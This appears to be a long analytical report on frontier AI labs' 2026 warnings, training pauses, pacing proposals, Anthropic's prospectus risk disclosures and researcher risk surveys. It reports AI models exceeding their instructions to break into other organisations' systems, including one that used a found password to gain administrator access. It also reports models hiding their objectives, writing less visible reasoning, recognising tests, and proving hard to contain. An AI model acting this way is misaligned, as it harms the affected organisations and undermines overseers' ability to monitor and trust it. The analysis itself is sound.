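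OpenAI wrote that it had "long believed" in such an organisation. It had indeed proposed international inspections in May 2023, but two years later Altman agreed with a senator that "heavy-handed" government approval of AI would be disastrous. Anthropic, by contrast, had never stopped warning. On 10 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems and to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of marketing, or of trying to lock in its own dominance.

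Anthropic's main evidence was how much of the code going into its own software was written by Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, the share was more than 80 percent, up from a few percent before February 2025. AI research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, so a company could automate nearly all of its programming without coming close to AI that improves itself. But such a steep rise in sixteen months was a kind of evidence that nobody had in 2023.

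The timing looked suspicious because, as Semafor pointed out, OpenAI had just joined Anthropic in both filing to go public and talking about a slowdown.

### The July letter

In July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had gone beyond their instructions and got past other organisations' digital security, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure came first, on 21 July, and the best-known victim was the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for what the models could do. A year earlier he had expected the arrival of superintelligence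 to be manageable.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reported signature counts range from 1,100 to more than 1,300 because people kept signing. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. The total had reached 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

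Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous. Some of them presumably thought that signing by name could hurt them, even though a chief executive had done so.

The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later.

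The signers appealed to the government because no company wanted to slow down alone and hand its lead to a less careful rival. That reasoning is sound, but it also meant that signing the letter carried little risk. ExxonMobil could safely support a carbon tax in 2009 because Congress was unlikely to pass one, and in July 2026 an international system for slowing AI looked hardly more likely.

By then the developers also had a practical reason to want rules. According to Nolan, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models, with little transparency and few rules to guide its decisions. Anthropic had lost the use of two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A company whose models officials can restrict at short notice may prefer written rules, even strict ones, whatever it thinks about the risk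 of extinction.

### Pachocki's essay

OpenAI went further on 6 September, when Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had made its models safe enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. These bars were close to what Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023.

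Pachocki gave two main reasons. First, results inside OpenAI gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems were improving themselves. He didn't publish those results, so readers couldn't check them. Second, OpenAI was losing its best way of monitoring its models, which was to read the reasoning they write out while they work. Newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they were getting better at controlling what they did write. This part of the essay is more believable than a general statement of fear, because a company gains little by advertising that it understands its own product less well than it used to.

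*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises figures OpenAI published the same day on how much of its research AI was doing. In mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning, so the agents were mostly doing an assistant's work. OpenAI hoped to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, but admitted it did not yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely.

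Kahn thinks Pachocki's argument is circular, because Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models was to defend against other smart models. It isn't quite circular, since hospitals and power companies may well need better AI to protect themselves from the AI that criminals will have. But every developer can give the same reason for hurrying, so the argument gives no basis for deciding when to stop.

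Pachocki also described a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that machines would become smarter than people within their lifetimes. They stayed at the office, he wrote, "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI warned about extinction that July, but its public tone then softened for two years, while the research that had alarmed Pachocki kept succeeding. He was recalling this in 2026, when OpenAI was again voicing alarm. If his recollection is accurate, reassuring results from the laboratory can't explain why Altman sounded calmer in 2025.

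### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

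Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him within hours, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

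Coxon had left and the others were not speaking for Anthropic, so none of these posts was strictly a warning by a firm. Anthropic's own statement came on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement on safety with China while keeping its limits on chip exports.

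Altman answered the same weekend, writing that pacing AI didn't mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." He wanted companies to start coordinating without waiting for a law. Later that month OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on standards "with or without government support", and on rules for when development should slow or stop.

Coxon may have affected the date of both chief executives' statements and the size of their audience more than the content. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer, Pachocki's essay came out before the resignation, and a detailed plan like Amodei's probably took longer than four days to write.

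### Why one post reached 100 million views

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of 150 million by 10 September. Earlier warnings drew far fewer. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. These figures cover different periods and count views rather than people, but the gap is too large for differences in counting to explain.

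Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to them. Polls first showed a majority against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 percent of people opposed having one nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants, and 77 percent worried about their electricity rates. In the first three months of the year, local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People already angry at AI companies about their electricity bills may be readier to share posts accusing the companies of gambling with everyone's lives.

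This helps explain why Leike's audience was small, but it explains little about Sharma's. He resigned just as opinion was turning. Opposition had only recently become the majority view in February. By September it had grown to roughly seven people in ten, and the audience for a resignation had grown a hundredfold.

Lichtenberg's other explanation, an availability cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described, better accounts for the size of the jump. If people share a post because others are sharing it, a small early advantage can become an enormous one. An influential account may have happened to repost Coxon in the first hour. But this explanation would fit almost any result, including one in which Sharma's post reached 100 million views and Coxon's reached one million.

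Lichtenberg gives too little weight to the events of the seven weeks before Coxon's post. AI models had broken into real companies. More than 1,300 employees had signed a letter about slowing down, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and its chief scientist had called for "extreme caution" two days before the post. None of that had happened when Sharma resigned. Readers who saw Coxon's post could connect it to events they had heard about on the news. Kuran and Sunstein would expect belief in a danger to grow this way, but it is also a sensible response to evidence.

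The posts differed as well. The line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post, which he calls "nearly identical", complains about one employer's priorities, whereas Coxon said that the people making a product thought it could kill everyone within about three years. Team leaders at the company he had just left then said publicly, under their own names, that he was right, when a company would normally say nothing or call him disgruntled. Their support probably made the resignation a news story rather than a sad post by a former employee. With only three resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

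The political response was also quicker than before. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Sixteen months earlier, he had invited Altman to condemn government approval of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. But Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

### The argument over motives

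On 27 September the Associated Press examined what Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from their warnings. Its story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), cited the stock market listings both companies were preparing and the congressional elections in November. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

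President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But that same week Trump had agreed with President Xi of China to share information on the dangers of AI, while telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Still, a company that wanted to please the White House in September 2026 would not have chosen to talk about extinction.

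The timing of the warnings provides a rough test of the two motives the AP described. The companies had less reason to try to influence the elections after 3 November, and Anthropic had less reason to use warnings to sell its shares once they began trading later that month. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI issued new warnings on 30 November, and Anthropic announced a delay to its next model at the same time. This test isn't decisive, because a listed company still cares about its share price and OpenAI had yet to list.

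It is also unclear whether investors wanted warnings. On the morning of 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but shareholders evidently didn't panic at the news that Anthropic was slowing down. Companies have less reason to avoid warnings that investors don't mind, and a company that has to list its dangers in a prospectus loses little by mentioning them elsewhere.

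Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harm already happening, such as the use of AI in weapons. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had said much the same in 2023. Her criticism fits military uses fairly well. It fits hacking poorly, though the AP also listed that among the subjects companies would rather avoid, because OpenAI's leaders were citing their own models' break-ins as a reason to slow down. However, Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September of another incident, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had failed to disclose.

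Critics also repeated the accusation of regulatory capture, which only partly fits the proposals for a federal law that Amodei published on 30 November. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually want a national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei argued against both, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he wrote that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. But he also wanted the law to require outside evaluators inside developers' offices, where Anthropic already had some and its rivals would have to catch up.

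Coxon's account is evidence against the marketing theory. If the warnings were advertising, executives would sound more frightened in public than in private, but he reported the opposite. He also gave up money to speak, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. His report of what executives say in private is hearsay, and he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, though he had worked in AI research for about three years there and at OpenAI. Marks, who had not resigned, supported his account by remarking that senior staff worry more.

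Private fear isn't proof of danger either. Kuran and Sunstein argued that people repeat their group's dominant view to win approval, and at a company founded out of concern about AI, that view is presumably that AI is frightening. Fear that arose this way would be mistaken but still sincere.

VandeHei and Allen wrote that they had talked with dozens of people inside the two companies over several months, and that these people sounded increasingly spooked, but conceded that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". On 24 November Axios gave more detail in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought engineers could fix the problem, while others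 wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Neither company dismissed the report, though a firm worried only about its image might have. But a rumour that a company has a model too powerful to sell can also improve its image, as people noticed with GPT-2 in 2019. The business professor Ethan Mollick had described Anthropic's June report as "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*), and nothing that came out by December gives a good reason to reject either part of his description.

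### What slowing down cost

Unlike in 2023, the companies acted as well as issuing warnings. OpenAI acted first, which surprised people who thought of Anthropic as the more cautious company. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced it had already paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

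The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though OpenAI gave no sum. Closer monitoring also used extra computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models used to do their work.

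That is a real expense, but it was smaller than the word "pause" suggests. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the slowdown, began to reach customers by early September. Any company whose software had just broken into another business would also have had to stop and repair its security, if only to avoid being sued. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in may have met a condition under which OpenAI had already promised to stop development until it had better controls.

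Outsiders could confirm the break-in that led OpenAI to pause, but not the pause itself. Hugging Face had detected the break-in on its own and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. The pause took place inside OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI did not name any outside body that had checked it when announcing the pause.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, this time halting training of its latest models as a whole, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause looked like a bigger sacrifice than the first because it had no end date, though OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident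 enough to resume. The pause was also useful to OpenAI within two days, when a spokeswoman cited it in reply to the AP's questions about the company's motives.

In September, Anthropic tried to solve the problem of checking. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as the company's own risk teams. The evaluators would report incidents, verify the company's safety practices and track how much of its research was being done by AI.

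In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used such access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation is equally consistent with fearing a race and with wanting to keep trade secrets. Anthropic did allow METR to say that evidence was missing, which most company reports don't tell their readers. METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

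On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would make two sacrifices of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he was now convinced that companies had to slow down. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). According to Landymore, the delay was not a response to any particular incident.

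Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where OpenAI thought a two-week pause worth announcing. It is still hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. It could go on selling and improving its existing models, and it might have had to wait anyway if it was short of computing power or behind schedule. Outsiders can't see when the next model would have appeared without the delay. Evaluators inside the company could find out and publish the answer if Anthropic allowed it and showed them its training plans from before the delay.

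The other sacrifice was a 14-day waiting period. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period could get longer. He wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

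Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose less work than it seems. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, waiting 14 days for it loses them 2.8 days of work at the old speed. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days. So the rule barely slows research while AI is a helpful assistant, but slows it more as AI takes over the research, which is when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters.

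Even then it may be far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the offer left him almost speechless (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He imagined six more generations of Claude after self-improvement took off. Fourteen days for each adds up to 84, so Anthropic would have given the world less than three extra months. The rule also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to make AI more capable rather than safer. Evaluators could check the dates more easily than those judgements.

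Altman's post came a few hours later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that proposed limits on superintelligence, he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Such a promise does not restrict any developer until one is about to build superintelligence. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, although developers who said they could not slow down usually cited competition as the reason. Altman cited the September pause as a sacrifice that OpenAI had already made.

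The two companies did begin to discuss what a shared limit might measure. In November Pachocki had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. He proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on this score, and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He noted that laboratories rarely share such data, and it could help a competitor, so both companies gave something up by releasing it.

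Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep making its models better at AI research. Each company also measures its own curve. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop at the same point, each would have to trust the other's figures, unless outsiders had access to both companies and permission to publish what they found.

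## Warnings the law requires: Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic chose when to publish its essays in 2026 and what to say in them. It had less choice about the prospectus for the share sale it announced on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). A company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers how they might lose their money, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. A statement of risk that the law requires is called a *compelled disclosure*. The threat of lawsuits can explain a warning in a prospectus even if the company doesn't believe it.

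### What the law asks for

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, sets out what a prospectus's risk section must contain in a rule called Item 105. A company must discuss the "material factors" that make its shares speculative or risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would care about, according to the text reprinted by the National Law Review. The version on FindLaw says the company must also explain how each factor affects it or its shares, and add a summary if the section runs past 15 pages. The SEC discourages generic risks but lets companies list them at the end, according to the law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*. A danger to the public therefore belongs in a prospectus only if it could also hurt the company.

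The main penalty for omissions is in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. Buyers can sue if the filing misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the filing, the banks that underwrote the sale, and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified. Most of these defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the filing was accurate. The company can't, so it can owe damages even for an honest omission.

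The law also limits how much buyers can recover and how long they have to sue. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. Suppose someone bought at that closing price, and the shares fell to $50 when it emerged that the prospectus had left out a serious security breach. She could recover at most $33 a share, because the law measures her loss from the offer price. She would recover less if Anthropic proved that part of the fall had another cause, and she would have to sue within three years of the offering. Section 11 therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to mention a breach that might come out next year, but little reason to word its warnings about human extinction carefully, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

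Only people who bought shares can bring these suits, so someone who was scared off by an exaggerated warning can't sue. Lawyers therefore include too many warnings rather than too few. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes how legal teams advise companies to list hazards as general as natural disasters, so that after a well-publicised disaster shareholders can't complain that nobody warned them.

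Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, was a commissioner in 2005, when the agency extended risk sections to annual reports. He and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on what worried managers most. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he complained that the sections had instead become "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When the SEC began to require summaries of long risk sections in 2020, many companies kept the long section and added a summary. Atkins wants to reduce the burden on companies, but some investors disagree with him. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability", according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Both may be right, since the fear of lawsuits leads companies to disclose unlikely dangers along with real ones.

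A 1995 law gives companies already on the stock market some protection for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts, if meaningful cautions come with them. But the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with a first public offering, so Anthropic couldn't rely on that protection. The law professor Amanda Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies going public don't share their projections. Anthropic could still use an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can defeat a lawsuit over an optimistic statement. These rules gave it one more reason to write long warnings and avoid promises about the future.

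### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Facebook (now Meta) made before its 2012 listing. The chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) also includes the quantum computing company Quantinuum, whose section ran to 50,400 words even though few people see its technology as a threat to human survival. Length is therefore a poor measure of danger. SpaceX is a better comparison because it owns the frontier AI developer xAI and went public under the same law. Its risk section took up 38 pages and Anthropic's 93, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), so the law evidently left Anthropic some choice about how much to say.

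The sentence that drew the most attention is full of conditions. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", by its own staff and by others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers didn't take appropriate precautions (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The sentence gave no probability or date, and didn't quite say whether the company shared the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appeared only briefly and in the passive voice (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as it could.

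Anthropic was more definite about smaller dangers. It disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them. It also wrote that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were "incomplete" and had already failed to stop some misuse.

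Anthropic expected some of these problems to get harder to detect. Its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". The models also write much of the company's code and increasingly do its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. In a September draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic said a model's awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also told investors that the models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop and check safety measures.

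Anthropic wrote that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The warning described how large the harm could be, not how likely it was. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance had already failed to fully cover a much more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic had also promised to compensate some other parties without an upper limit.

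In each case Anthropic explained how the danger could harm the company. It warned, for instance, that weak safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and that even a disaster caused by another developer's AI could turn the public against the whole industry. Item 105 requires this focus on the company, though it sounds callous beside a warning about extinction.

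### The prospectus and the essays

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk for years with little consequence, but is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That liability makes it riskier to leave a danger out, but hardly riskier to overstate one than it would be in an essay. After Amodei wrote in September that AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months, leaving the subject out would have been reckless, because any shareholder who later sued could have produced his essay. Anthropic's earlier warnings therefore help explain the one in its prospectus, so the prospectus warning is weak evidence that its managers had learned anything new by October.

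Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

The prospectus contains commercial facts that Amodei had little reason to put in an essay about slowing down. Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue, and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety work competed with computing power and salaries for limited funds. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this plan failed.

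Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage", according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But Anthropic also warned investors that progress might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", so the contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Still, an investor who learns that Claude is speeding up Anthropic's research may well think the shares are worth more.

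The voluntary statements gave dates, proposals and some figures that were missing from the prospectus. In September Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing had gone to safety work during one week in July, but its draft prospectus that month didn't disclose how much it spent on safety research. In his essays, Amodei also asked governments for particular rules and argued that the whole field should slow down.

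Anthropic's voluntary statements were not always more alarming than the warnings the law required. After Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson told a newspaper that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company told investors that its safeguards were incomplete. Both statements can be true, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still have incomplete ones, but they would have given newspaper readers and investors rather different impressions.

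The two kinds of statement differed most on whether Anthropic would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its offices but would otherwise pace its work only if the rest of the industry did too. At the stock exchange on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that eleven days later the company delayed training its next model. Anthropic may have changed its mind in those five weeks, or it may have already intended to wait but not wanted to promise this to people who could sue if it didn't.

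### What other companies disclose

Few companies discuss AI in these terms in their annual reports, though most large ones now mention it as a risk. In 2025 Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. These companies wrote mostly about lawsuits, regulation and competitors, and many of the passages were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. The most common worry was damage to the company's reputation.

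Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so they probably worry about chatbots that embarrass them, not about losing control of a superintelligence. The steep rise may reflect real new dangers, since many companies adopted AI in those years. It may also reflect lawyers copying each other, because a company is easier to sue if it leaves out a risk that most others in its industry mention.

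### The objections and the sale

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposed that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, but Chakravorti thinks those reports describe effort rather than results.

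The public has something like the document Chakravorti wants. In February 2026 Anthropic published a long *Risk Report* on whether its models might sabotage its work, among other dangers. Its voluntary scaling policy also covers whether the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". But these documents aren't part of a share offering, so someone who relied on them couldn't sue under section 11. They also concentrate on catastrophe, while Chakravorti's examples include a doctor who lost skills by relying too much on an algorithm and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and didn't mention the loss of skills. However, some of his examples involve other companies' systems, which Anthropic could hardly be expected to account for.

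Others wanted more scrutiny of the share sale. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed a closer look "before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". David Sacks, who had long accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, said after Coxon's resignation that the company shouldn't go public until someone had investigated his claims. On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organised a statement against Anthropic.

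Anthropic sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion despite the warning, and the price ended the first day 17 percent above the offer. Most buyers had probably heard the warning long before October and had already taken it into account, so buying the shares doesn't necessarily mean they disbelieved it. A first-day rise is also common, because banks often set the offer price below what they expect investors to pay.

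Even investors who fully believed the warning might have bought shares. Suppose one investor thinks AI will be fairly ordinary software and values a share at $60. Another thinks AI will transform the economy and make the share worth $120, unless it kills everyone, which she considers 20 percent likely. Money in the bank would be just as useless to her if everyone died, so that risk gives her no reason to keep it there. She could sensibly pay up to $120, twice as much as the investor who isn't worried. She might prefer to spend the money while she can, but that preference would be hard to detect in one company's share price.

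Anthropic's share price should react more to a disaster that ruined the company but left most people alive. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests investors would notice safety problems as lawsuits, tighter regulation or slower releases. But shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares. If an accident did more damage than the company could pay for, the victims would bear the rest, and the share price wouldn't reflect it.

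## Whether estimates of the risk moved with the warnings

AI developers warned loudly about extreme risk in 2023, some softened their warnings in 2025, and the warnings returned in 2026. If the firms were only reporting their own risk estimates, those estimates should have risen, fallen and risen again. Few executives have published a probability, and fewer have published the same kind of probability twice, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting contests and remarks by well-known people in the field.

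### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. One question asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows the probability they gave that outcome, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

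| Round | Researchers invited | Answers (response rate) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | 9% |
| June–August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% |
| Autumn 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% |

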